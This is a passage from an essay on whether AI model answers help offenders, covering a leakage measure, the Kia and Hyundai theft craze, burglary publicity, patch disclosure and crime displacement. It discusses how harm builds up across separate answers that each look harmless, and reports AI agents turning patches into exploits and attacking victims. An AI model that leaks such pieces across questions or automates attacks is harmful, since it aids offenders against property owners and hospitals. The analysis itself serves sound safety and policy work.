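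The gap between knowing and doing is even smaller on a computer, because an AI model can do part of the work. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. Access raised their productivity on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points. None of the tasks was criminal, but the result suggests that Kenney's barrier is weaker for computer crime than for crimes people commit with their hands.

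People don't necessarily gain skill from a model's help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. How people use the help seems to matter. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that learning gains lasted at least a week for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a trial with 52 software developers, found that AI help lowered comprehension except when the developers used it for explanations.

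An offender who relies on a model without learning has to keep asking for help, and each question gives the model another chance to refuse. An offender who asks for explanations may need the model less over time. Unfortunately, that offender also sounds more like an honest student than one who asks the model to do the whole job.

Machines may eventually also replace some of the manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Its users need less practical expertise, but people built it, restocked it and repaired some of its failures. The demonstrations did not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

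The trials weaken Kenney's argument but don't overturn it. Models already supply much of the *techne* and a growing part of the judgment that used to come from experience. They have helped less with manual skill, and they don't remove the dilemma about practice, because an offender still has to obtain materials and work with them somewhere. The participants in the trial were given a laboratory and didn't have to hide their work. But if AI reduces the number of attempts a beginner needs, police and neighbours also have less time to notice.

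### Measuring a leak

It would be useful to put a number on how much an answer reveals. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a way to do this when there is a specific fact that the provider wants to withhold. Take the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer before reading and the probability afterwards. The simplest measure is

leakage = log₂ (probability after ÷ probability before).

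Suppose a shop has four doors, exactly one of which has no alarm, and a burglar does not know which. He gives each door a probability of 1 in 4. He then learns that both doors on the north side have alarms. The door without an alarm must be one of the other two, so its probability rises to 1 in 2. The probability has doubled, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the leak is one bit.

The same formula shows why obvious advice is harmless. A thief who is already 95% sure of something can gain at most log₂(1 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.07 bits, from hearing it confirmed. For marginal uplift, the "before" probability should be the one the thief would reach after consulting the next best source.

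The ratio alone gives the same score, about 3.2 bits, to a reader who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% and one who goes from 10% to 90%, although the first still knows almost nothing. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the final probability, which lowers the first reader's score to about 0.03 bits and the second's to about 2.9. In the four-door example, the leak becomes ½ × 1, or half a bit.

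Now suppose the burglar also learns, in a separate conversation, that both doors facing the street have alarms. If each side of the building has one street door and one yard door, only the south yard door is left. Either answer alone would have left him with a 1 in 2 guess. Together they take him from 1 in 4 to certainty, which is two bits on the simple measure. With the weighting, each answer alone scores half a bit, but the pair scores 1 × 2, or two bits, which is twice the sum of the separate scores. Each answer only names doors that have alarms, which a shop might willingly advertise.

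This is why a provider can't judge safety one answer at a time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the expected leak from any single answer is at most ε, the expected leak from *k* answers is at most *k* × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. The limit for a single answer has to hold even for a reader who already has the other pieces, since the last piece may be what lets that reader work out the method.

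Limiting what answers reveal can also hurt honest users. Ignoring the extra term, a provider that wants to leak at most one bit over 20 questions has to keep each answer to 0.05 bits or less, which would be nearly useless to someone with a good reason to learn the fact. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that such limits involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

Accumulation matters much less for crimes whose steps are common knowledge. Each entry in the joyriding table, such as the offender entering a parking lot, gives an adult reader close to zero bits of information, and seven such entries add up to little. Accumulation matters more for site assessments and technical crimes, where the separate facts are uncertain and few people could put them together.

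The measure has limits too. Glukhov and colleagues could calculate it because they used multiple-choice questions and a language model in the role of the reader, which gave them the probabilities they needed. Those probabilities aren't available for real thieves. The formula also gives the same weight to a bit of information about a bicycle lock as to a bit about a weapon, so the provider still has to estimate the harm separately. And it covers only "knowing that", so it doesn't measure whether a burglar who is certain which door has no alarm can open it.

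### What criminologists leave out

Whenever criminologists publish interviews with offenders, they have to consider what readers could learn by combining the details, mainly to protect the offenders. Hutchings and Holt interviewed six researchers, including each other, who had studied people involved in hacking and online fraud. The researchers often published excerpts from their interviews but did not share whole transcripts, because someone might combine the details and identify the speaker. They also removed identifying details when they transcribed the recordings, and one then deleted the audio.

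This can conflict with funders' demands for open data. One researcher dealt with the conflict by letting people view the material in person at an archive but not online. In the terms used for AI models, this combines a limit on content with some control over access.

The researchers worried mainly about anonymity, police requests, their own safety and distress to the interviewees. One researcher told participants not to mention crimes they were planning, because knowing about them might oblige the researcher to inform the police. Hutchings and Holt give no rule for leaving out an offender's methods to stop readers copying them.

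Six people who study one family of crimes can't represent all of criminology. If some writers do withhold whole scripts, as Dehghanniri suspected, they are using their own judgment. It is hard to know how often this happens because the literature has no record of scripts that were never published.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues went through a more formal review. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and approved the paper. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so it wasn't wholly independent. The paper shows, among other things, the stages at which most beginners give up or fail. People who plan defences against biological attacks need to know this, but an attacker could also use it to decide where to look for help.

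## Does publicity about methods and countermeasures change crime?

A purpose-based refusal rule assumes that some people would commit a crime if they knew how. Outside computing, the best evidence that such people exist comes from a wave of car thefts in the United States. Publicity can also reduce crime, because news about prevention seems to deter some offenders.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

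Many Kia and Hyundai cars of model years 2011 to 2021 had no immobiliser. The two companies fitted one as standard on only 17% of their 2011 models, compared with 92% for other brands, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. *Challenging A Viral Vehicle Theft Dare* (Shapiro, 2023) puts the number of unprotected cars on American roads at 9 million. Even so, before 2020, owners of the two makes filed insurance claims for theft about as often as other drivers, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025).

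In 2021 a loose group of teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing these cars by a simple method. Their videos became popular nationwide in June 2022. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, measured what happened next in 60 large cities, using monthly police counts that journalists obtained through public-records requests.

Rollins compared the change in thefts of Kias and Hyundais with the change in thefts of other cars in the same cities. If police cut their patrols, for example, thieves should take more cars of every make, and the comparison cancels that out. The calculation is easiest to follow in the 34 cities with the most Facebook friendships with the Milwaukee area. Monthly thefts of the two makes there rose from 0.22 to 1.76 per 10,000 residents, while thefts of other cars slipped from 3.57 to 3.51. The relative increase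 is

(1.76 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (3.51 ÷ 3.57) ≈ 8.1.

Rollins's full statistical model, which also accounts for factors such as unemployment and weather, gives 8.04 for these cities and 7.55 for all 60. In a typical city, monthly thefts of the two makes rose from about 10 to about 75. Over 15 months, that came to some 64,000 extra stolen cars.

Insurance claims followed a similar course. Among cars that the two companies later identified as needing a software fix, claims peaked in mid-2023 at more than 37 a year per 1,000 insured cars. The average for all manufacturers stayed below 3.

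The timing and geography both suggest that the videos drove the thefts. Google searches for the videos' main hashtag jumped around June 1, 2022, about a month before searches for "Kia theft" did, so people were looking for the videos before they looked for news of the thefts. The rise in thefts was also about 55% larger in cities with closer ties to Milwaukee than in other cities. Those cities differ in other ways, such as having slightly more crime, but the result held when Rollins controlled for crime, poverty, income and several other factors.

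The extra thefts don't seem to have replaced other crimes either. In a larger sample of 825 police departments, the better-connected half had 22% more vehicle theft than predicted from the other half, and no fall in burglary, other theft or violence. If established criminals had switched to an easier offence, at least one of these other crimes should have fallen.

### Knowledge or attention?

The videos taught a method and also showed teenagers that stealing a Kia could make them popular online. Rollins could not separate the two effects but thinks attention was the main motive. In the better-connected places, arrests for vehicle theft rose by an extra 33% among people aged 18 to 25, with no clear change among those aged 31 to 35. The median age at arrest was 31 before the videos spread.

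Fortune (2023) reported that police departments in a dozen cities blamed part of the rise in juvenile arrests on "performance crime", meaning offences that people commit to show off online. Criminologists were more cautious about how much teenagers had contributed to an increase in thefts that began during the pandemic.

The online craze was about Kias and Hyundais, so a stolen Honda would have earned the thief less approval as well as being harder to start. The fact that thefts of other makes barely changed therefore doesn't prove that knowledge mattered.

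Events before June 2022 are better evidence that knowledge of the method mattered. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias had already surged in Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles, which is why Rollins left those cities out of the comparison. In 2021, theft claims for the two makes were over 30 times their 2019 level in Wisconsin and over 10 times in Colorado (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2021). Rollins attributes the early surges to thieves discovering the weakness and telling people they knew. Nobody has traced who told whom, and the Milwaukee teenagers were already filming themselves by then. Still, the surge in Colorado was large even though there was no national craze to join.

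I tentatively conclude that many people had not been stealing these cars because they didn't know how, and that the promise of attention then made the effect of publicizing the method much larger.

The sevenfold rise is a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot's answer to a private question, because such an answer can supply the method but not the audience. The crime was also unusually easy to commit from instructions alone, since it took little skill or equipment and suitable cars were parked on most streets.

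### What the software fix did

In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software update that stops the car from starting without a key in the ignition. It came with a window sticker to warn thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated cars with eligible cars without the update, allowing for model, state, month, the driver's age and other factors. Updated cars had 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car and 46% fewer theft claims overall, including those for stolen parts and belongings.

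Owners chose whether to get the update, and those who did may also have parked more carefully, which would make the update seem more effective than it was. But claims for cars without the update fell too, especially in late 2024. If thieves had begun to avoid the two makes altogether, which criminologists would call a diffusion of benefits, the comparison understates the update's benefit. By December 2024, only about 40% of eligible cars had the update, yet claims across all eligible cars were around 70% below their peak.

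The fix can't account for all of that decline. The craze may have faded on its own, and car theft was falling generally. American vehicle thefts dropped 23% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *NICB* (2025). Thieves still targeted Kias and Hyundais, which made up four of the ten most stolen models in that period, as Auto Remarketing's *Vehicle thefts drop 23% in first half of 2025, continuing downward trend* reported.

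Vandalism claims were 50% higher for updated cars than for cars without the update. The institute suggests that thieves broke into cars they wrongly thought they could start. If so, the update often stopped the theft but not the attempt, and the owner still had to pay for a broken window. A countermeasure deters only thieves who know about it, and they could easily miss a small sticker at night.

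### Publicity for burglary schemes

In *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) studied whether publicising prevention work adds to its effect. They evaluated 21 Home Office-funded projects to reduce burglary in the north of England. A typical project covered about 4,000 households, started around April 1999 and ran for two years. The projects' work included fitting locks, gating alleys and organising neighbourhood watches.

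Every project had some publicity. Newspaper articles and leaflets were common, and 12 projects ran a planned publicity campaign as a separate measure. Few addressed offenders directly, but one recorded method was sending them Christmas cards.

Bowers and Johnson compared publicity with burglary in each three-month period, allowing for the trend in the surrounding police area. Burglary tended to fall when publicity increased. It also fell when more agencies joined a project, but the amount spent per household made no clear difference. Four of the five most cost-effective projects had run a planned campaign. These campaigns cost £17,900 on average, compared with £24,698 for the average measure.

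This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only 21 projects, and publicity was not assigned at random. Well-run projects may have been better both at preventing burglary and at getting into the newspapers. Bowers and Johnson raised this possibility because field researchers had rated the projects with planned campaigns as better managed in nearly every respect. Projects that spent more on advertising prevented more burglaries on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

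It is also unclear whom the publicity influenced. A leaflet could reduce burglary by deterring burglars or by reminding residents to lock the back door.

### Crime that falls too early

If offenders react to news of a measure, crime may fall before the measure is in place. Criminologists call this an anticipatory benefit. *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention* (Smith, Clarke and Pease, 2002) looked for it in evaluations covering 211 sites. Only 52 cases had enough detail to show when crime began to fall, and in 22 of those it fell before the measure started.

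Crime in a Vancouver commuter car park dropped after a bicycle patrol was announced but before it began. In Burnley, in northern England, crime began to fall a month before workers installed the first security camera.

The count of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks. Crime figures for small areas fluctuate, and in a series with no trend the figure falls from one month to the next roughly half the time. Smith and colleagues set no minimum size for a fall, so chance could have produced many of their cases. They called their search crude and listed ten possible explanations, including publicity, seasonal changes, police who recorded too much crime while applying for funds, and staff who started work before the official date. Places often get a scheme after an unusually bad spell, and crime there would probably have fallen anyway.

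Bowers and Johnson could test some of these explanations. They added 21 projects from the Midlands to their own and divided each area's burglary rate by the rate in the rest of its police force area. In the quarter before the projects began, this ratio was significantly lower than its average over the previous seven quarters and about as low as in the two years that followed.

The ratio had been fairly steady until then, which makes it less likely that the projects simply started after a period of unusually high crime. There was no similar dip a year earlier, so the season is an unlikely cause. The result also held when Bowers and Johnson used each project's own start date instead of a common one. They thought it unlikely that police had manipulated the records, and pointed out that lowering the figures before the start would only have made the projects look less successful.

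The evidence that publicity was the cause is weaker. Only five of the 21 northern projects had recorded publicity before their official start. Bowers and Johnson suggest that word of mouth accounted for the rest of the effect, which is plausible but hard to check. The two studies also overlap, because Smith and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the same northern projects among their examples.

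Publicity seems to work better when it includes local detail. Smith and colleagues note that general campaigns have usually had little effect, and they limit their argument to news of specific action in a specific place. In Stockton, police used decoy cars to catch thieves for a while before publicising the tactic, and vehicle crime fell more clearly once the publicity began. The earlier arrests may have made the publicity believable. Evidence on other campaigns is often poor. According to *Appendix B*, the POP Center's table of past efforts, many relied on anecdotes to judge their success.

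Clarke and Eck advise police that they can create anticipatory benefits deliberately if they understand how offenders see the situation and have a way to deceive them. Smith and colleagues imagined a crackdown that police would announce but never carry out, which would cost almost nothing. They admitted that police would have to lie or exaggerate. The tactic would presumably stop working once offenders noticed that nothing had happened.

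### How offenders learn

Before social media, someone who wanted to learn a criminal method usually needed to know a person who used it. Rollins cites earlier research on how people learn criminal skills from peers at school, in their neighbourhoods and in prison. The early surges in Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles are consistent with this, since knowledge that passes between acquaintances should stay local for a while. The videos allowed people to learn the method without knowing anyone who used it.

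Unlike a video, an experienced criminal can spot a beginner's mistakes, introduce a buyer for stolen goods or advise against a bad target. Online tutorials are better at spreading a fixed procedure to many people. The Kia theft method suited tutorials because it was short and worked on millions of similar cars.

An experienced burglar already knows how to commit a burglary, so a description of the method may help him less than news of a countermeasure, since he can learn from it which street to avoid or which lock to study. A beginner may lack only the method, if the crime needs little practice.

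The arrest figures from the Kia thefts are consistent with this difference. The increase was mostly among people younger than the usual car thief, as expected if established thieves already had their own methods. But age is only a rough measure of experience, and young people also watched more of the videos and cared more about the attention, which could also explain the pattern.

For a refusal rule, this means that how much the same answer adds to someone's ability to offend depends on who is asking. It adds almost nothing for an experienced thief but may add a lot for a willing beginner who has not already found a video.

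### Warning owners without teaching thieves

Publishing a countermeasure is different from publishing a method, even when both concern the same weakness. The owner of a 2015 Hyundai needs to know whether the car has an immobiliser, whether the update is available for it, and that the update works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob. None of this explains how to steal the car. The videos showed the theft method, which the owner does not need to know.

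When a company announces a fix, thieves also learn that cars without it are vulnerable. This problem is more serious in software, where the fix itself can reveal the flaw. By February 2023 the Kia method was so widely known that thieves could learn little from the announcement. If the companies had found the weakness before thieves did, they would have faced a harder choice between warning owners early and keeping quiet until a remedy was ready.

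Hyundai worked with TikTok and other platforms to remove videos of the theft method, but Fortune reported that new ones kept appearing, followed by new thefts. The cars still needed to be fixed, because suppressing a method is slow once many people have copies of it, while an update to a car lasts.

The burglary projects publicised locks, patrols and gates without explaining how to get past them. Their results therefore support telling people that protection exists, but they don't show whether it is safe to publish the details of a burglary.

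### Crimes that leave no record

Both kinds of evidence leave out cases. Researchers studied the Kia videos because the thefts were hard to overlook. Nobody counts the criminal tutorials that thousands of people watch and no one uses, so we can't tell how often publishing a method leads to crime. Police figures also don't show how many people watched the Kia videos and did nothing, or tried once and gave up.

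Deterrence is even harder to observe. A burglar who reads a leaflet and stays at home leaves no record, so researchers have to infer deterrence from a falling burglary rate, which has many other possible causes. Interviews could help, but offenders may not remember crimes they decided against, or may credit their own judgment rather than the leaflet. The vandalism claims for updated Kias and Hyundais are rare evidence of thefts that probably failed, but they include only the attempts that did enough damage for an owner to claim.

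## Do software patches and vulnerability notices help attackers?

Unlike the Hyundai and Kia update, many software fixes come out while few people know about the flaw, so the fix can help attackers find it. In computer security, the flaw is called a vulnerability, a method of attacking through it is an exploit, and an update that removes it is a patch.

A patch replaces faulty code with corrected code. Anyone with both versions of a program can compare them and see what changed. If the new version checks whether a user is allowed to open a file and the old one didn't, the missing check was probably the flaw. An attacker can then look for computers that still run the old version.

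A patch is the clearest case of defensive information that also contains information attackers can use. A leaflet can recommend a better lock without explaining how burglars open the old one, but a company can't repair a program without changing the code. By Glukhov and colleagues' proposed measure of leakage, a patch to one line in a million reveals about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20) to someone who had no idea where the flaw was. The attacker still has to work out how to use the flaw, which used to take a lot of skill.

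### From discovery to attack

Typically, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The company writes a patch and releases it with a public notice that lists the vulnerable versions and indicates roughly how serious the flaw is. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Some owners install the patch the same day, while others take months or never do it. Attackers can read the notice too, and they target owners who haven't installed the patch.

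The patch doesn't always come first. Attackers sometimes find a flaw, called a zero-day, before the software's maker knows about it. A researcher may publish before there is a patch, or the company may not act on the report. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, recalled giving one company nine months' notice before publication. The company spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson thought that little might get done without the threat of eventual disclosure.

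Some companies release patches without saying what they fix, to avoid revealing the vulnerability to attackers. An opinion article in SecurityWeek argues that this mostly withholds information from defenders, since skilled attackers will compare the old and new versions anyway and customers can't tell how urgent the update is. The article accepts a short delay in disclosure for software that runs on the company's own servers, because customers have nothing to install.

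### What disclosure does to attacks

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) started from the attacker's costs and gains. Suppose an attacker makes *k* attempts on computers chosen at random. A share *n* of all computers runs the flawed program, and a share θ of those already has the patch. The expected number of successes is

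k × n × (1 − θ).

An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts to exploit a program installed on 20% of computers can expect 2,000 successes before anyone patches, 1,000 when half the owners have patched, and 100 when 95% have. The attack is worth launching if the successes bring in more than it costs to build and use the exploit. A patch lowers the cost of building the exploit on the day it comes out, but the share of patched computers rises only as owners install it. Attacks on a previously unknown flaw should therefore jump after the patch is released and later decline.

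Arora and colleagues studied whether patches and vulnerability notices help attackers, using records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch.

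In the simplest comparison, publishing a secret flaw without a patch was associated with 0.74 more attacks per computer per day, while patching an already public flaw was associated with 0.48 fewer. Publishing a secret flaw together with a patch was associated with 0.25 more, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The results changed with the statistical method. When Arora and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between flaws, patched flaws attracted slightly more attacks than public ones without a patch, reversing one of the earlier findings. When they also allowed for the time since each patch, patching a known flaw reduced attacks again, by about 31 a day. With estimates as far apart as 0.48 and 31, the size of the effect can't be trusted. Attackers had used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so the estimates rest on little data.

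The timing of attacks is more suggestive. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days when it wasn't, which Arora and colleagues took as a sign that attackers learned from patches. But companies may have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted to exploit, which would produce the same difference.

Secrecy didn't prevent attacks either. In 37 of the 153 cases where attackers targeted a flaw during an observation period, the flaw was still secret.

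In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer of a vulnerability tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which software or security companies hear first. They used a log of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Writing for LSE Business Review, the two researchers reasoned that attackers give up on an exploit once it stops working, so firms must have put countermeasures in place earlier. The researchers didn't conclude that limited disclosure was better.

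The same number of attacks can cause different amounts of damage. Alerts record attempts, and an early attempt is more likely to reach an unpatched computer. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods with many new flaws. They suggest that attackers may choose those periods because security staff are overloaded.

### How quickly attackers move now

Recent figures on the speed of attacks look contradictory because they cover different intervals. Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business, measures the time from a patch's release to the first attack. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, which means the first attack came, on average, a week before there was a patch to learn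 from.

A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull that average below zero even if most attacks came after the patch. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws with a first known attack in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, the attack came on or before the day the flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue. That share was about 29% in 2025, and Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026* put it at 23.6% in 2024. The median time from catalogue entry to known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

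Microsoft's 2026 security report puts the median time from discovery of a flaw to a usable exploit at under 24 hours (Blake, 2026, *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*). This is much shorter than Garrity's 80 days, but the two figures are compatible because an exploit can exist for weeks before anyone uses it or a victim notices.

Attackers already knew about roughly a quarter of the flaws they use before the public notice came out, so those notices could mainly help defenders. For the rest, attackers may have learned something from the notice or the patch, though some attackers would have found the flaws anyway.

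AI has made it easier for attackers to learn from patches. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, explains that a patch used to give defenders time because attackers had to find the relevant change, understand it and reconstruct the original flaw. A language model can now explain the change in seconds, and asking again after a wrong explanation takes almost no effort.

Attackers have also automated the later steps. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, November 2026) reported on a system that Google's researchers had discovered. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the system ran on an attacker's server, where it watched for updates to popular web applications, wrote exploits from them and launched the attacks without human help.

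A campaign that began on August 31, 2026 shows how quickly attackers can use public flaws against defenders who respond slowly. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, describes one person directing a few hundred AI agents against a print-management program. The agents used two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into their first real victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision.

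Even withholding the patch may not keep a flaw secret for long. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, using only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet while volunteers prepare a fix, which is difficult if a rumour is enough to find it.

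The overall counts of exploited flaws had changed less by mid-2026. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, much the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. These counts end before the August campaign and Google's discovery, so they may already understate the change.

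### Does openness help both sides equally?

Long before language models, programmers argued about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. In 2002 Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, it helps both equally.

The proof rests on a standard model of how software improves. Testers find the easy flaws first and remove them, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that the next test reveals a flaw is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The same *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours would have with open code, which leaves more flaws behind. But the attacker is also slowed down by a factor of λ. The attacker's chance per test is therefore

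(1 ÷ λ) × K ÷ (t ÷ λ) = K ÷ t,

exactly as before. For example, 10,000 hours of open testing might leave a program in which an attacker needs 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If secrecy makes everyone ten times slower, the testers leave flaws that would take 1,000 hours to find in open code, and the attacker again needs 10,000.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, complained that people had misread this as a claim that open systems are never better. He had listed many reasons why one might be better than the other in practice. For instance, IBM tended to fix bugs in its mainframe software only the eighth time someone reported them.

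Attackers also need to find only one flaw. In Anderson's extreme example, a program has a million flaws, and finding any particular one would take a billion hours. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the defender has removed the one the attacker found is about 0.1%.

Another assumption of the model is that a flaw is removed as soon as it is found. That is reasonable for a company testing its own program, but not for a published patch, which everyone can read on the same day but which has to be installed on each computer separately. Anderson's equality therefore gives little reason to expect that a published patch helps attackers and defenders equally.

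In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire wanted to reconcile two slogans, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". To determine when disclosure helps more than it hurts, he sorted cases by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
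| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

The location of a minefield belongs in the military box because a map would help the enemy, and the army has little to learn from outsiders' comments. A patch for a little-known flaw fits best under information sharing because both attackers and defenders gain a lot from it.

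How well secrecy protects a defence depends largely on whether attackers can try again. A hidden trap works well against the first attack on a base, and an army may not get a second chance to attack. But hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with little effort or risk and learn from each attempt, so secrets about it don't last. Shops are in between, since a shoplifter can come back and look around but risks being recognised.

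Swire concluded that public disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to install the defence. An army can identify its own soldiers and give them orders, so it has less need to publish.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's view that there is no necessary difference between computer and physical security. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. Defenders who can't see attacks depend more on disclosure to learn about a weakness. Undetected attacks also make it harder to find out whether keeping a flaw secret has worked.

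### Where the software rule stops working

By 2019, AI researchers were using arguments from software security to defend publishing models that could write fake news. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against applying these arguments to AI. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often helps defence because a company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret achieves less.

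Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete fix was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses still have no vaccine, and knowing how to build a nuclear weapon hardly helps someone design a shelter.

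Social habits can be even harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. A company could require a call back to a known number before large payments, but it would have to train its staff and accept the delay.

Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. AI probably enlarges this group by helping less skilled people use a patch to build an attack. It may also remove some attackers from the group, because those whose AI can find the flaw unaided don't need the patch.

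### The race between repair and attack

These arguments mostly come down to how quickly defenders can act on information compared with attackers. Count both times from the day of the notice. If attackers have a working exploit after *a* days and an owner finishes the repair after *r* days, the owner is exposed to that exploit for

r − a days, or not at all if r is smaller than a.

Suppose attackers need 16 days, as in the honeypot study. An owner who takes 43 days to patch is exposed for 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 42 days. An owner whose computer patches itself on the first day is not exposed in either case. Faster attackers therefore do the most harm to owners who were already slow to patch.

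The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 survey of breaches, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The survey looked at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be under attack. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. Workload may be one reason, since IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, compared with 11 the year before. The data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine notes, so this year's AI tools played no part in the slowdown.

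These delays weaken Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and everything else. A company can send out a patch in minutes, but users may not install it. New US guidance calls for some repairs within three days when the flaw is especially dangerous or attackers are already using it, Garrity reports.

Slow repair is not a reason to withhold notices. Without a notice, many owners would never patch, so *r* would have no limit, and attackers could still find the flaw. But when repair is slow, it is worth looking for ways to let owners repair their systems before attackers can read the patch. In 2008, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* suggested sending out encrypted patches and releasing the key once most computers had a copy. The reader acknowledged that this would be a problem for the many companies that want to test a patch before installing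 it.

### A shop, a household and a hospital

Programs for running websites accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count, and many of the flaws were in add-ons for WordPress, which plenty of small shops use. Prompt publication helps a shop whose website updates automatically, but if it doesn't, an attacker may read the notice weeks before the owner does.

A shopkeeper can act on a list of common shoplifting methods in an afternoon, and experienced thieves learn little from it. A newly discovered way to defeat the security tags would be different, because the shop might wait months for the manufacturer to supply better tags.

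A household has less time and expertise. Its phones and laptops probably update themselves, but its router may not, and several familiar router brands had newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Some old models no longer get patches, so their owners have to buy new ones. Locks take even longer to fix because someone has to pay for each replacement. Even the free Hyundai and Kia update reached fewer than half of the eligible cars in nearly two years. Nobody can warn millions of households without attackers seeing the warning too, so a public notice is usually the only option. As with the cars, the notice only needs to include which models are affected and what to do.

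A hospital's expert staff may read the notice on the first day and still be unable to install the patch right away. They can't always switch off a scanner that patients need, and the manufacturer may have to approve the patch first. Verizon's figure of 43 days covers organisations in general, and some hospital equipment could easily take longer. In the meantime, the staff can disconnect the machine from the wider network or block the kind of traffic an attack would use. To do that, they need to know how an attack would reach the machine, and they may want to try a real exploit to check that the block works. The hospital therefore needs more of the offensive detail than the household does, and for longer. But hospitals are far fewer than households and easier to identify, so a manufacturer can warn them privately before it tells everyone else.

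## When one way of offending is blocked, do offenders find another?

A hospital that disconnects a vulnerable scanner from its network blocks one line of attack, but the attacker may target another machine or another hospital instead. Criminologists call this displacement. If displacement were always complete, prevention would only move crime around, and a chatbot that refused to explain one method would do little to stop anyone who could switch to another.

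Displacement can take six forms. Suppose a town puts locked gates across the alleys behind a row of houses because burglars have been getting in at the back.

- Place: the burglars go to a street without gates.
- Time: they come at an hour when residents leave the gates open.
- Target: they break into shops instead of homes.
- Method: they get in at the front.
- Offence: they give up burglary and steal cars.
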